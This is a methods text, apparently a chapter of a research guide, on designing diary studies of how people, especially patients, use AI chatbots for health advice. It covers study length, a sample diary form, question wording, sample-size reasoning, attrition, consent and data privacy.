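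Signals are more useful for tracking something continuous, such as worry about a symptom, or for spotting AI that participants haven't noticed. A message might read, "Open your last web search. Is there an AI summary at the top?" People tolerate fewer signals a day in longer studies. According to *Mobile Web-Based Monitoring and Coaching*, a study of people with chronic migraine, schedules of ten or more signals a day usually run for only one to several days, while four to six a day can continue for weeks.

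### Set tasks and chosen moments

Some researchers set the tasks themselves instead of following ordinary use as it happens. Mittal and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people to learn about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google. On each of eight weekdays, participants received a subtopic, used their tool for at least 10 minutes and then wrote about it for at least 20 minutes.

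Because both groups had the same task, differences between their diaries can reflect differences between the tools. About a third of the ChatGPT entries described starting with a narrow question, often one tailored to the person, compared with 4% of the Google entries. Diaries of people's ordinary use would not allow this comparison, since people take different questions to different tools. But only 14 of the 40 people assigned to ChatGPT and 21 of the 40 assigned to Google finished, so the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. Assigning a topic also means the study cannot show when people would choose to use AI on their own. The researchers did ask participants to describe at least one other search from the same day, but left those answers out of the paper.

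Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, let participants choose what to record. Before interviews of about two hours, daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore each reported three experiences that they found "interesting or noteworthy, either positive or negative". They recorded a video of one or two minutes for each, showing the exchange and talking through it. The videos take little effort to make and are meant to give the interviewer concrete cases to ask about. Three chosen moments cannot show how often something happens or whether it is changing, so the paper's claims about sustained use depend on the interviews. Letting participants choose also favours memorable experiences. A patient whom a chatbot has wrongly reassured may not find the exchange noteworthy, because she doesn't know the reassurance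 was wrong.

For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. They then invited them to complete an optional one-week diary, hoping the interviews had built enough trust for people to share intimate chats. Twelve took part, and another shared a full chat log. Participants searched their chat histories and added screenshots in response to 13 prompts, on topics such as the start of the relationship or a difficult conversation. Chen and Hiniker avoided daily entries because the key moments could have happened at any point in relationships that had sometimes lasted more than a year.

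Under the definition used here, this is closer to a guided look back than a diary. The screenshots preserve what the participant and the chatbot wrote, but participants chose which to share and described their feelings from memory. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), which appears to draw on the same participants, mentions that people still in a relationship could also include conversations from the study week, a useful addition. A patient diagnosed a year ago could similarly look back at the first weeks and then keep an ordinary diary.

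### How long the study should last

The studies that Janssens and colleagues collected ran for a median of 17 days, and the middle half lasted between 7 and 30 days. The team concluded that no gold standard exists, because the right design depends on the research question. A good way to start choosing a design is to consider how fast the change under study happens.

| What the researcher wants to see | Speed of change | Reasonable length |
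|---|---|---|
| Worry before and after a chat | Minutes | One or two weeks, if chats are frequent |
| The weekly pattern of use | Days | Two weeks, to cover each day of the week twice |
| Reactions to a new model | Days to weeks | Two weeks before the release and four after, if the date is known |
| Reliance on a chatbot during treatment | Months | One-week diaries at diagnosis, at the start of treatment and three months later |

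The lengths in the table are starting points, and rare events need more time. If a patient has a health question once a week on average, and the questions arise independently, there is about a 14% chance that a two-week diary will contain none. Over four weeks, the chance falls to about 2%. Health questions tend to cluster around symptoms and appointments, so the risk of an empty diary is higher than these figures.

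Consequences also take time to appear. The woman with the numb toes called her doctor nine days after she first asked the chatbot. If she was equally likely to first ask on any day of a 14-day diary, the diary would include the call only 36% of the time, because she would have to ask in the first five days. In a 28-day diary, the figure would be 68%. An easier remedy than a much longer diary is to stop collecting new entries after four weeks but keep asking about the earlier ones for another ten days.

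Researchers should also give participants time to settle in. Mittal and colleagues excluded the first day's entries from their analysis because participants were still getting used to the writing, and participants in *Say It My Way* began with three lightly structured days. Participants' circumstances may also change during the study. The two weeks of Kobiella's study covered a research phase of the course and then a more creative one, so a difference between the weeks could reflect the change in work rather than growing experience with ChatGPT. For the same reason, researchers running a health study should note the dates of appointments, test results and new medicines.

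### A one-page form for a patient

The form below is for a four-week study in which patients make an entry each time they look for health information or advice. The times are estimates for someone typing on a phone, and researchers should check them in a pilot with patients.

| Item | Wording | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | What was happening just before you looked for information or advice? | 1 |
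| 2. Question | What did you ask or type? Please copy the words if you can. | ½ |
| 3. Screenshot or transcript | If you are willing, add a picture or copy of the answer. Cover anything private. | 1 |
| 4. Feeling | How did you feel about this health matter just before you asked? And just after you read the answer? (Two scales from 1, very worried, to 7, very calm) | ½ |
| 5. Belief | What do you now think is going on, or needs doing? Had you thought of this before you asked? | 1 |
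| 6. Action | What, if anything, have you done about it so far? "Nothing yet" is a fine answer. | ½ |
| 7. Clinician | Have you contacted a doctor, nurse or pharmacist about it? (Before I asked / since I asked / no, but I plan to / no) | ½ |

An entry takes about five minutes. The patient answers items 6 and 7 again three and ten days later, which takes about a minute each time. A patient with three questions a week would spend about 20 minutes a week on the diary. Participants in *Learning by Chatting?* spent at least 30 minutes a day, which would be too much for many people who are ill. Every evening, patients also answer one question with a single tap: "Did you look for any health information or advice today that you have not recorded?"

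Item 1 asks what was happening rather than why the patient asked a chatbot, because "why" can sound like a request for a justification. This wording also leaves room for reasons that no researcher would have listed, such as the unfriendly receptionist.

Item 2 collects the patient's actual words because Cheng and colleagues found that people often misjudge what kind of help they ask AI for. It also lets patients who do not want to share a whole conversation share only their question. Those who add a screenshot showing the question can skip this item.

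Item 3 lets a clinician judge the advice later. It also captures AI summaries in search results, which a donated ChatGPT history would not contain. Participants in *Generative Confidants* shared at a high rate, which is encouraging, but they had to be comfortable discussing their personal experiences, and patients may be more reserved.

Item 4 has worry at one end and calm at the other, so patients can report a change in either direction. Patients give the "before" rating from memory, though usually a recent one. Asking for it before the chat would be more accurate, but a worried person would then have to fill in a form before looking for help.

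Item 5 matters most for safety, because two patients can read the same answer and form different beliefs. The researcher can compare the belief with the screenshot and see, for example, that a patient took "see a doctor if it persists" to mean "it's probably nothing". The second half of the item records whose idea it was while the patient can still remember.

Item 6 needs the follow-ups because people often act days after they read an answer. The woman with the numb toes would have written "nothing yet" on the first evening and, on the tenth day, mentioned her call. Item 7 is separate because patients may not count a quick word with a pharmacist as doing something. Its answer options also record whether the contact came before or after the question.

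The form leaves out ratings of trust and satisfaction. Volpato and colleagues needed a trust rating because they were studying trust, but researchers studying what patients do with advice can leave it for the exit interview.

### Wording that leans one way

Kobiella and colleagues asked, "Did the quality of your work improve by using ChatGPT?" Participants answered on a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone whose work got worse and someone whose work stayed the same would both have to disagree, so the answers cannot separate harm from no effect. The only change that the question mentions is an improvement, which may also nudge people towards reporting one. A better version would be:

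"Think of the main task you used ChatGPT for today. Compared with your usual work on this kind of task, was the result much worse, a little worse, about the same, a little better or much better? Or can't you tell?"

This still measures an impression, but participants can now report change in any direction. Another of the survey's questions, "Why did you decide not to use ChatGPT today?", has a similar fault. Some participants will not have decided anything, because they had no need for it that day. "What was the reason, if there was one?" would suit them better.

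Questions can presume harm just as easily. Patients who are asked "Did the chatbot's answer delay your visit to the doctor?" learn what the researcher suspects. Items 6 and 7 collect the dates without suggesting an explanation. Mittal and colleagues offered participants an optional template for entries that included the words "one aspect I found unsatisfying or challenging was". It also had a blank for useful things, but anyone who followed it after a smooth session had to find something to complain about. Since both groups received the same template, the comparison between them is more reliable than the overall number of complaints.

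Chen and Hiniker's template for milestone conversations included the words "I realized the relationship had changed because I felt", which assumes that the relationship changed. They reduced the problem by telling participants they could rewrite the sentence, leave blanks or skip it. A patient filling in a clinic's form may feel less free to do that. Before the study starts, researchers can try the form on one person who likes chatbots and one who distrusts them, and reword any question that either cannot answer truthfully.

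## Deciding how many participants and entries are enough

Once the form works, the researcher has to decide how many patients should fill it in and for how long. That depends on what the study is meant to find out. For example, some patients may change the dose of a medicine after asking a chatbot. A study can look for the range of practices, including whether anyone does this and what else patients do with chatbots. It can try to understand the practice, including what the patients had read and why they didn't ring a pharmacist. Or it can estimate what share of all patients do it.

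Diary studies would be too small to estimate how common a behavior is even if they used random samples instead of volunteers. If 10 patients in a random sample of 25 changed a dose, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the true figures compatible with that result) would run from 23% to 59%. Estimating the figure to within five percentage points would take almost 400 people. Finding the range of behaviors and understanding them takes far fewer people, but researchers disagree about how many.

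### When further interviews add little

Researchers who justify the size of an interview study usually cite saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. In *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, Hennink and Kaiser (2022) reviewed 23 articles that tried to test when this happens, 17 using real data and six using statistical models.

A typical saturation test starts with a finished set of interviews that researchers have coded, which means labelling each issue a participant raises, for example "asked the chatbot before the doctor". The testers go through the transcripts one at a time, count the new codes in each, and note when new codes become rare. In just over half of the articles based on interviews or focus groups, the testers also shuffled the transcripts, because the order can affect how soon saturation seems to occur.

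Apart from a few outliers, the tests on interviews reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. One outlier needed only five because it was looking for broad categories among medical students, and another needed 20 to 40 because it was looking for themes that held across four countries.

Most of these studies interviewed similar people, such as patients with one disease, about a narrow topic, and Hennink and Kaiser warn against using their range as a general rule. None of the tests used diaries. Saturation after nine of 25 interviews means only that the first nine people raised nearly everything that the 25 did, so the tests cannot detect a practice that none of the 25 mentioned. Interviews held online, as many now are, may need larger samples. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, cite estimates of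 30 to 67 for them.

It takes fewer interviews to hear about an issue than to understand it. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi tested both in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation* (2017), using 25 interviews about what keeps patients in HIV care. Nine interviews contained 91% of the codes, but it took 16 to 24 before further interviews revealed no new side of an issue. Common, concrete issues reached that point within nine interviews, while rarer and more abstract ones took longer or never reached it.

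The same is probably true of chatbots. Nine patients may be enough to learn that people ask about side effects. It would probably take many more to learn what patients mean by "I trust it", because one patient may mean that the answers are usually right and another may mean that the chatbot never makes her feel stupid.

### The objection to saturation

Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed reflexive thematic analysis, a widely used method in which researchers code text and group the codes into themes that answer the research question. Researchers keep reinterpreting the data and may split, merge or drop codes until the end. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke argue that saturation makes little sense for this method because it assumes that the meaning is already in the transcripts and can run out. If meaning comes from interpretation, a new reading is always possible,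 so researchers have to judge for themselves when to stop collecting data.

Braun and Clarke also argue that many saturation tests use broad codes that stay close to the interview questions, which should worry even researchers who think codes are there to be found. If the interviewer asks every patient about trust, and "trust" is a code, it will appear in the first interview. They call saturation in such cases "virtually inevitable". In the HIV study, the first interview supplied 53% of the codes, which suggests that many were of this kind.

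They also suspect that researchers often choose a number for practical reasons and mention saturation afterwards. Another paper had cited them as recommending at least 12 interviews to reach saturation, which they had never recommended. Other evidence supports their suspicion. Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues (2018) examined 214 health articles in *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, and only 60 gave any reason for their sample size. Hennink and Kaiser, who defend saturation, report that none of the articles that claimed it backed the claim with the study's own procedures.

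Wutich and colleagues reply that researchers misuse the guidance because it is still too limited, and that more testing would fix this. They suggest separate minimums for different aims, such as nine interviews to list themes and 24 to understand them. They also point out that researchers who cannot estimate a sample size are at a disadvantage when applying for grants.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Braun and Clarke accept that saturation may suit fairly structured interviews with similar people about concrete matters. Saturation could therefore work for a study of when and where patients consult a chatbot, but it is much less suited to a study of how they come to rely on one.

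The main alternative is information power, which Malterud, Siersma and Guassora (2016) proposed in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*. The more relevant information a sample holds, the fewer participants a study needs. They list five factors that affect this number, which might apply to a diary study of AI use.

| What matters | Fewer participants will do if | More are needed if |
|---|---|---|
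| Aim | The study covers one use, such as making sense of blood test results | It covers any health question put to any AI tool |
| Participants | All of them do this regularly | Some hardly ever do |
| Existing theory | Earlier work suggests what to look for | The researchers are starting from scratch |
| Quality of the dialogue | Entries are detailed and the interviewer knows them well | Entries are thin and interviews short |
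| Analysis | The researchers follow a few people closely | They compare many people with one another |

Researchers can use information power to justify a sample size but not to calculate one, so two careful researchers could use this table and arrive at 12 and 30 participants. Ethics boards and funders still want a figure in advance. Braun and Clarke suggest naming a provisional range and settling the final number during data collection, once it is clear how rich the material is. Researchers might write "15 to 25 participants, with a review after the first 12 exit interviews" in a proposal and list what they will look for in the review.

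### Why varied tools and change over time push the number up

The tests do not clearly show that varied participants require more interviews. Only three of the interview tests in the 2022 review had varied samples. Two needed 16 interviews and one needed nine. Wutich and colleagues report that in the four-country study, the more varied sample reached saturation after as few as 18 interviews, while the more uniform ones took 35 to 39.

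A study that covers several AI tools has fewer participants using each one. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks and let them use any LLM they liked. The patients used 11 tools, but 20 of them used Doubao, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot, while only two used ChatGPT and one used Qwen. Researchers can learn a fair amount about Doubao from such a study but almost nothing about how the tools differ, such as whether one answers questions about doses while another sends the user to a pharmacist. Comparing two groups roughly doubles the number of participants needed, so researchers who don't need the comparison may do better to restrict the study to one or two tools.

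Studying change over time divides the sample further, because not everyone goes through the change. Cao and colleagues recruited 25 patients who expected several medical visits in the coming month, but three had no visit during the study and another three had only one. A study of how patients use a chatbot between one appointment and the next would have had 19 participants. New themes can also appear at the last interview, so enough participants have to remain by then to explore them.

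Diaries partly offset the need for extra participants, because someone who has written 20 entries and then talked for an hour supplies much more material than someone interviewed once, which increases information power. No test has shown by how much. For a study of one tool over one stage of an illness, 20 to 25 people remaining at the end seems a defensible target. Each further group the researchers want to compare needs about as many again.

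### What a small study can miss

Saturation does not help with rare but dangerous practices, because interviews can stop producing anything new long before anyone describes one. Simple probability is more useful here. If a share p of all patients do something and researchers choose n patients independently at random, the chance that none of them do it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the practice at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

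| Share of patients who do it | Chance of at least one among 12 people | Among 25 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 93% | 99.6% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 93% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 72% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 22% | 299 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which gives n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p), where P is the chance the researchers want. For p = 0.01 and P = 0.95, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or about 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

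Hennink and Kaiser list this formula among the statistical models and advise against planning interviews with it. The formula assumes a random sample, and researchers rarely know how common a practice is before they study it. Hennink and Kaiser think such formulas lend interview research "a misleading veil of scientific authenticity". That is a fair objection to using the formula to choose a sample size, but the formula still helps in judging what it means when a finished study did not find something.

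Suppose none of 25 diarists changed a dose on a chatbot's advice. If one patient in five did this, a random sample of 25 would almost certainly include a case, so the practice is unlikely to be that common. If one in twenty did, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no cases. The highest share that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is about 11%, which can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of participants (here, 12%). The researchers can say that the practice is probably not very common among patients like these, but not that it never happens or that the chatbot is safe in this respect. A harm that affects one user in a hundred would reach 100,000 of every ten million users, but a study of 25 people would have only a 22% chance of including anyone affected.

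Even these figures are too high, because a participant has to both do what is being studied during the study and report it. Suppose one patient in ten will at some point change a dose on a chatbot's advice, but only a quarter of those do so during the four weeks of the diary. The study could then observe this in only 2.5% of patients, and the chance of at least one case among 25 people falls from 93% to 47%. If only half of those patients would mention it, the chance falls to 27%. The calculation is also less certain because people who agree to write about their health for a month may be more careful with medicines than those who don't.

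One well-documented case, with the diary entry, the chat and the patient's account, is enough to show that a practice happens and how it came about. Showing that it doesn't happen takes much more evidence, so small studies are far better at discovering risks than at ruling them out.

### Why 277 entries are worth fewer

Diary studies often report their size in entries, which makes them look larger than they are. Sackitey, Sheth and Vardoulakis (2026), in *Navigating the LLM Health Era*, collected 277 entries about health-related LLM use over 14 days from 36 people, 18 in the United States and 18 in India. US participants included personal context in 71 of 132 prompts (54%), and Indian participants did so in 42 of 144 (29%). The reported P value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, is below .001.

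An ordinary test comparing two percentages treats every entry as independent, but eight entries from one person usually provide less information than one entry from each of eight people. Someone in the habit of telling the chatbot her age and diagnoses will do so in nearly every entry, so her eighth entry adds little to the first seven.

The design effect is the factor by which repeated entries from the same people shrink the effective sample size. It equals 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of entries per person and r measures how much more alike one person's entries are than entries from different people. Every entry counts in full when r is 0, but when r is 1, a person's entries are all the same and together count as one.

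The comparison uses 276 entries from 36 people, or about 7.7 each. With r at 0.3, the calculation goes like this:

1. The design effect is 1 + 6.7 × 0.3, which is about 3.
2. The 276 entries are then worth about 92 independent ones, 44 from the United States and 48 from India.
3. Treated as independent, the entries put the gap at about 4.2 standard errors (the usual measure of how far a result can stray by chance), which gives a P value of about .00003.
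4. A design effect of 3 makes the standard error larger by the square root of 3, or 1.73. The gap is then 2.4 standard errors, and P is about .02.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption. Only the entries themselves can show what r is, and the result depends on it.

| Assumed r | Design effect | Approximate P value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | .00003 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | .001 |
| 0.3 | 3 | .02 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | .05 |
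| 0.7 | 5.7 | .08 |

The abstract by Sackitey and colleagues mentions descriptive statistics but no adjustment for repeated entries. Their P value doesn't show whether they adjusted, because an adjusted analysis would also give a figure below .001 if r were small enough. The difference in personal context would remain significant with a moderate r, but the difference in expressive prompts might not. US participants wrote expressive prompts in 29 of 131 entries and Indian participants in 11 of 137, which gives a P value of about .001 without adjustment and about .06 with r at 0.3. The true adjusted P values are probably somewhat higher, because the formula assumes that everyone writes the same number of entries, and uneven numbers increase the design effect. Even with adjustment, 18 people cannot represent a whole country.

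The simplest remedy is to analyse people instead of entries. The researcher calculates the percentage of each participant's entries that include personal context, then compares the 18 US percentages with the 18 Indian ones. A multilevel model, which estimates r from the data, uses more of the information but requires someone confident with statistics.

Because of the design effect, 25 people who write 28 entries each produce 700 entries that are equivalent to about 77 independent ones when r is 0.3. Fifty people who write seven entries each produce 350, equivalent to 125 independent ones. Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking for more entries when comparing groups. Long diaries are still worth the trouble for studying change in the same person, because each participant's early entries are the baseline for the later ones.

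### Recruiting enough people to lose some

All these numbers are for participants who remain at the end. Attrition, the loss of participants between enrolment and the final analysis, can be large even in short studies. Two recent diary studies, one of patients and one of people who used chatbots for emotional support, reported participant numbers at each stage in enough detail to use for planning.

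| Stage | Cao and colleagues, patients, four weeks | Volpato and colleagues, emotional support, two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | Not reported | 178 |
| Met the criteria | 75 | 61 |
| Enrolled | 42 | 32 |
| Withdrew, lost contact or did not finish | 7 | 8 |
| Excluded because entries were too brief or irrelevant | 10 | None reported |
| Analysed | 25 | 24 |

The patient study kept 60% of those who enrolled, and the emotional-support study kept 75%. To work out how many people to enrol, researchers divide the number they need at the end by the share they expect to keep. The protocol for *Support for young people who are distressed by hearing voices* uses this calculation for its interviews. With 24 people needed for a full understanding and an expected loss of 25%, the target is 32 per group. At the patient study's retention rate, the target would be 40.

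Recruiting enough participants takes longer than many timetables allow. Only about a third of the people who expressed interest in the emotional-support study were eligible, and about half of those consented. At these rates, researchers would need about 190 people to express interest in order to finish with 25. Asking participants to donate their chat logs too would probably raise that number.

Longer studies of ill people can lose far more participants. *Developing longitudinal qualitative designs* (Calman, Brunton and Molassiotis, 2013) describes a project that planned to interview cancer patients four times, from diagnosis to a year later. Four of the 18 people with lung cancer and one of the 11 with brain cancer completed the last interview. Almost all the others in these groups had died or become too unwell. Every patient with breast or gynaecological cancer completed all four interviews.

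An average attrition rate would have been badly wrong for every group in that project. At the lung cancer rate, a study would need to enroll 54 people to keep 12 to the end. The team recruited extra people at the start, but found that this overstretched the researchers and did not work well. Calman and colleagues recommend over-recruiting only where the patients' outlook makes heavy losses likely. Another option is to shorten the study. Most of the losses in the lung and brain cancer groups came after the six-month interview, so a six-month study would have kept many more of these patients and been less demanding for people who were very ill.

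### How excluding thin diaries removes light users

The patient study lost more participants to exclusion than to withdrawal. Cao and colleagues removed ten people because their entries were consistently too brief or had little to do with their health, which is understandable in a study that depends on detailed accounts. But a diary can be thin because the participant was careless, was too ill to write much, or rarely asked a chatbot anything and so had little to report.

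The people who remained were heavy users. They submitted 587 entries about consulting an LLM or a clinician, an average of 23 each over 28 days, and nobody submitted fewer than eight. A patient who asks a chatbot something once a week would have submitted about four. The paper does not report how often the ten excluded people used an LLM, so it is unclear whether any of them were infrequent users. The payments also favoured frequent use. Participants received $1.50 for each valid entry but nothing for a day marked "No consultation today", so someone who submitted an entry every day would earn $42 over the four weeks, and someone who submitted one a week would earn $6. This may have led some participants to consult an LLM more often.

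Excluding participants who write few diary entries can change a study's findings. In a hypothetical study of 40 patients, 28 use a chatbot almost daily and 12 use it about once a week. Fourteen of the frequent users and two of the occasional ones act on the chatbot's advice without asking a clinician, which is 16 of 40, or 40%. If the researchers exclude the 12 occasional users because their diaries are thin, the figure becomes 14 of 28, or 50%. The interviews also lose the people most likely to explain why they stopped asking a chatbot.

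Requiring a minimum number of entries, as the emotional-support study did with three, causes the same problem when participants write an entry only after a particular event. Minimums are fairer when participants get questions every day, whatever they have done. *Evaluation of an online intervention to promote hearing protective behavior* describes a study that asked daily questions for 28 days and excluded people who answered fewer than 75% of them. A rule like this measures compliance, the share of requested entries that a participant completes, so someone who uses a chatbot once a month can still reach 100%.

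Researchers can apply the same principle to AI diaries by basing the minimum on the number of days answered and paying for "nothing today" at the same rate as any other entry. People with sparse diaries should still get an exit interview, even a short one, because it is the best way to tell a light user from someone who lost interest in the study. If some diaries are unusable, the researchers can report how many there were, how often those participants used AI according to the screening survey, and whether the main findings hold when those diaries are included.

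## Consent, privacy and burden for participants who are ill

A four-week diary study of 25 patients still needs an ethics board's approval. In the United States, the board works from the Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many federal departments. The rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Many universities also follow it for other studies, though not always exactly. Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations*, the board can adapt the criteria for minimal-risk research that has no federal involvement. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or a routine examination.

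The board must find that the study meets every requirement in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. For a diary study of patients who use chatbots, the requirements come down to these questions, in the regulation's order:

1. Have the researchers kept the risks as low as a sound design allows? The main ones are leaks of private information, distress, tiredness and misplaced trust in a chatbot.
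2. Are those risks reasonable, given what participants and science stand to gain?
3. Is the choice of participants fair?
4. Will each participant, or a legally authorised representative, give informed consent?
5. Will the researchers document that consent?
6. Where appropriate, will they monitor the data to keep participants safe?
7. Where appropriate, will they protect privacy and keep the data confidential?
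8. If some participants are vulnerable to pressure, what extra safeguards will they have?

Under the Social Security Administration's version of the Common Rule, *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, a review board considers only the risks and benefits that result from the research. If a patient already asks ChatGPT about her tablets, its bad answers are not a risk of a study that only records them, but they are if the researchers suggest, supply or pay for the chatbot. Cao and colleagues recruited people who already used LLMs, but their introductory session also covered which tools were available, including medical ones, how to get access, and examples of suitable questions. Any patient who then tried a new tool did so partly because of the study. Researchers who assign patients to a chatbot to measure its effect on their health are running a clinical trial under HHS's definition.

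### Consent that participants can renew

A patient who signs a consent form at the start of a diary study agrees to share conversations she has not had yet. She may expect to write about numb toes and then, in the third week, ask the chatbot about a miscarriage, her drinking or whether to leave her husband. Researchers can list kinds of information on the form, but nobody can tell her what she will disclose. Interviews have the same problem, because good follow-up questions lead people to say more than they planned.

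Publishing interviews can put participants' privacy at risk even if they consented and some details were redacted. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts of professionals talking to an AI interviewer about their work and use of AI. The participants had agreed to publication, but the script for one group also promised that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 scientists' interviews that mentioned a publication and linked six of them to the specific work despite Anthropic's redactions. Li suggested hiding the dataset and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that they had consented to the release of raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".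 A spokesperson told Northeastern University (2026) that the company follows rigorous protocols in research where people expect anonymity.

Participants did consent, but they could hardly have foreseen which harmless details would together identify them. A team studying patients cannot leave that judgment to them. Under the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, the main international statement of ethics for medical research, researchers are always responsible for protecting participants, even those who have consented. The Declaration is not a law, but many ethics boards and medical journals expect researchers to follow it.

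The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki calls for consent to the collection, processing, storage and foreseeable secondary use of data. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards* lists AI, re-identification and commercial misuse among the reasons for the new wording. A consent form for a diary study should therefore state whether the team plans to archive patients' entries or run them through an AI tool.

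Researchers can renew consent at five points without making the study much longer:

- **With each entry.** Sharing a screenshot is optional, and the patient can delete an entry after sending it.
- **Halfway through.** A short message asks, "Would you like to carry on as before, carry on without screenshots, remove something, take a break or stop?" It should not mention anything the patient has written, because a relative may see the phone.
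- **Before the exit interview.** The researcher lists the entries to be discussed, and the patient strikes out any she would rather leave alone.
- **After the interview.** The patient checks the anonymised material.
- **Before archiving.** She answers a separate yes-or-no question, so that she can take part without agreeing to the archive.

The form should also state what patients can still withdraw at each stage, because researchers cannot remove a quotation from a published paper. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, so a patient who consented with one tap should be able to withdraw with one tap.

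Illness can also impair a participant's ability to consent, for example through an infection, strong painkillers or a progressive disease. Researchers who expect this can ask her at the start what they should do with her diary if it happens, and whom they should call.

### Mistaking the study for care

Patients can sign a consent form that describes research and still believe they have enrolled in a kind of treatment, a mistake ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Diary studies make this mistake easy because patients report symptoms daily to people from a hospital or university, and may assume someone would call if an entry looked worrying. They may also assume the clinic has vetted the chatbot, particularly if they heard about the study from their own doctor.

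Cao and colleagues saw a key ethical challenge in the risk that patients would mistake LLM output for professional advice. They stressed at the introductory session and in a written guide that the tools were supplementary. They then offered no corrections for four weeks, whatever the chatbots answered, so that they could observe ordinary use. The warnings were sensible, but a patient who has just described a chatbot's advice to researchers could take their silence for agreement. The warnings also came at the start, before the habit of consulting LLMs had grown. One participant recovering from surgery asked LLMs every day about things like her diet, sleep and exercise.

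Before a patient signs, the researcher can ask her, "If you write tonight that your chest hurts, who will read it, and when?" If she answers "the nurse, tomorrow morning" and the team reads entries once a week, she has misunderstood the study. The correct answer depends on the team's plan for entries that suggest a patient is in danger, and the consent form should state it in one plain sentence next to the emergency number. The form can add that OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their chatbots as no substitute for care, as The Washington Times (2026) reports.

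### Where a health conversation goes

By the end of a study, several organisations may hold the same conversation about a patient's symptoms, under different rules.

| Who holds a copy | Main rules in the United States | Main rules in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | The health privacy law HIPAA if a hospital, clinic or insurer provides the chatbot; otherwise mainly consumer protection law | GDPR, which allows the use of health data only with explicit consent or under another listed exception |
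| Provider of the diary form | HIPAA possibly, if it works for a hospital; otherwise mainly consumer protection law and its contract | GDPR, under a written contract with the research institution |
| Transcription service | HIPAA possibly, if it works for a hospital; otherwise mainly consumer protection law and its contract | GDPR, with extra conditions if recordings leave the EU |
| Research team | The Common Rule if it applies to the study; HIPAA too if the team uses a hospital's patient records | GDPR, with explicit consent or a research exception in EU or national law |

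The chatbot company receives a participant's health information before the researchers do. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information held by health plans, most health care providers, clearinghouses that process health data, and companies working for any of them. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Mobile Health Apps Interactive Tool*, HIPAA probably does not cover information in other apps, even if it originally came from a hospital. HIPAA does not bind OpenAI or Anthropic when people use their ordinary chatbots, so a blood test result can be protected in the hospital's computer but not in the photo a patient uploads to her own ChatGPT account.

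The FTC can still act against a company that shares health information after implying that the information would stay private. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires most health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about breaches, although it is less clear how far the rule applies to general-purpose chatbots. But a hospital that offers a chatbot app to its patients could be liable under HIPAA if the app wrongly discloses their information, according to HHS (2019).

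Chatbot companies also do research on these conversations. Microsoft does not class the Copilot study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues as human subjects research because, it says, such work is not designed to produce generalisable knowledge. That is debatable for a published paper that draws lessons for health AI in general, but the label probably matters little in law, since the Common Rule covers only research with federal involvement. The company may analyse participants' conversations whether or not they join a diary or interview study, and withdrawing from the study does not delete the company's copy. Researchers should not ask patients to keep chats they would normally delete.

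The provider of the diary form receives the entries and any attached chats. Cao and colleagues relied on their provider's strict ban on unauthorised use or disclosure of the data. That ban doesn't specify whom the provider authorises, in which country it stores the entries, when it deletes them or whether it trains AI on them, so researchers should ask about these before choosing a provider. Participants in that study sent their chats as screenshots or web links. Screenshots with the participant's name covered are safer, because a shared link usually opens for anyone who has it and may work long after the study ends.

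A transcription service receives recordings of patients' voices, which are harder to disguise than text. If participants dictate their entries, the dictation software may send recordings to another company. Researchers can delete each recording once they have checked the transcript against it.

The research team usually replaces names with codes, but under the GDPR, coded entries are still personal data for a team that can link the codes back to names. Data count as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. AI tools that search the web make identification easier, so a transcript that counted as anonymous a few years ago may no longer do so. If the participants' own nurses help with the analysis, they may recognise a patient from a single anecdote, so clinicians should not see raw entries unless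 the patient has agreed.

### Other people in the chats

Patients also ask chatbots on behalf of others, as the Copilot study showed, so a month of their chats will almost certainly contain information about their children, parents and partners. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is any living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, even if the two never meet. A participant's mother may qualify if the diary describes her dementia and the team could easily work out who she is. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which covers the participant's own chat about her mother, but the exemption doesn't cover researchers who collect that chat.

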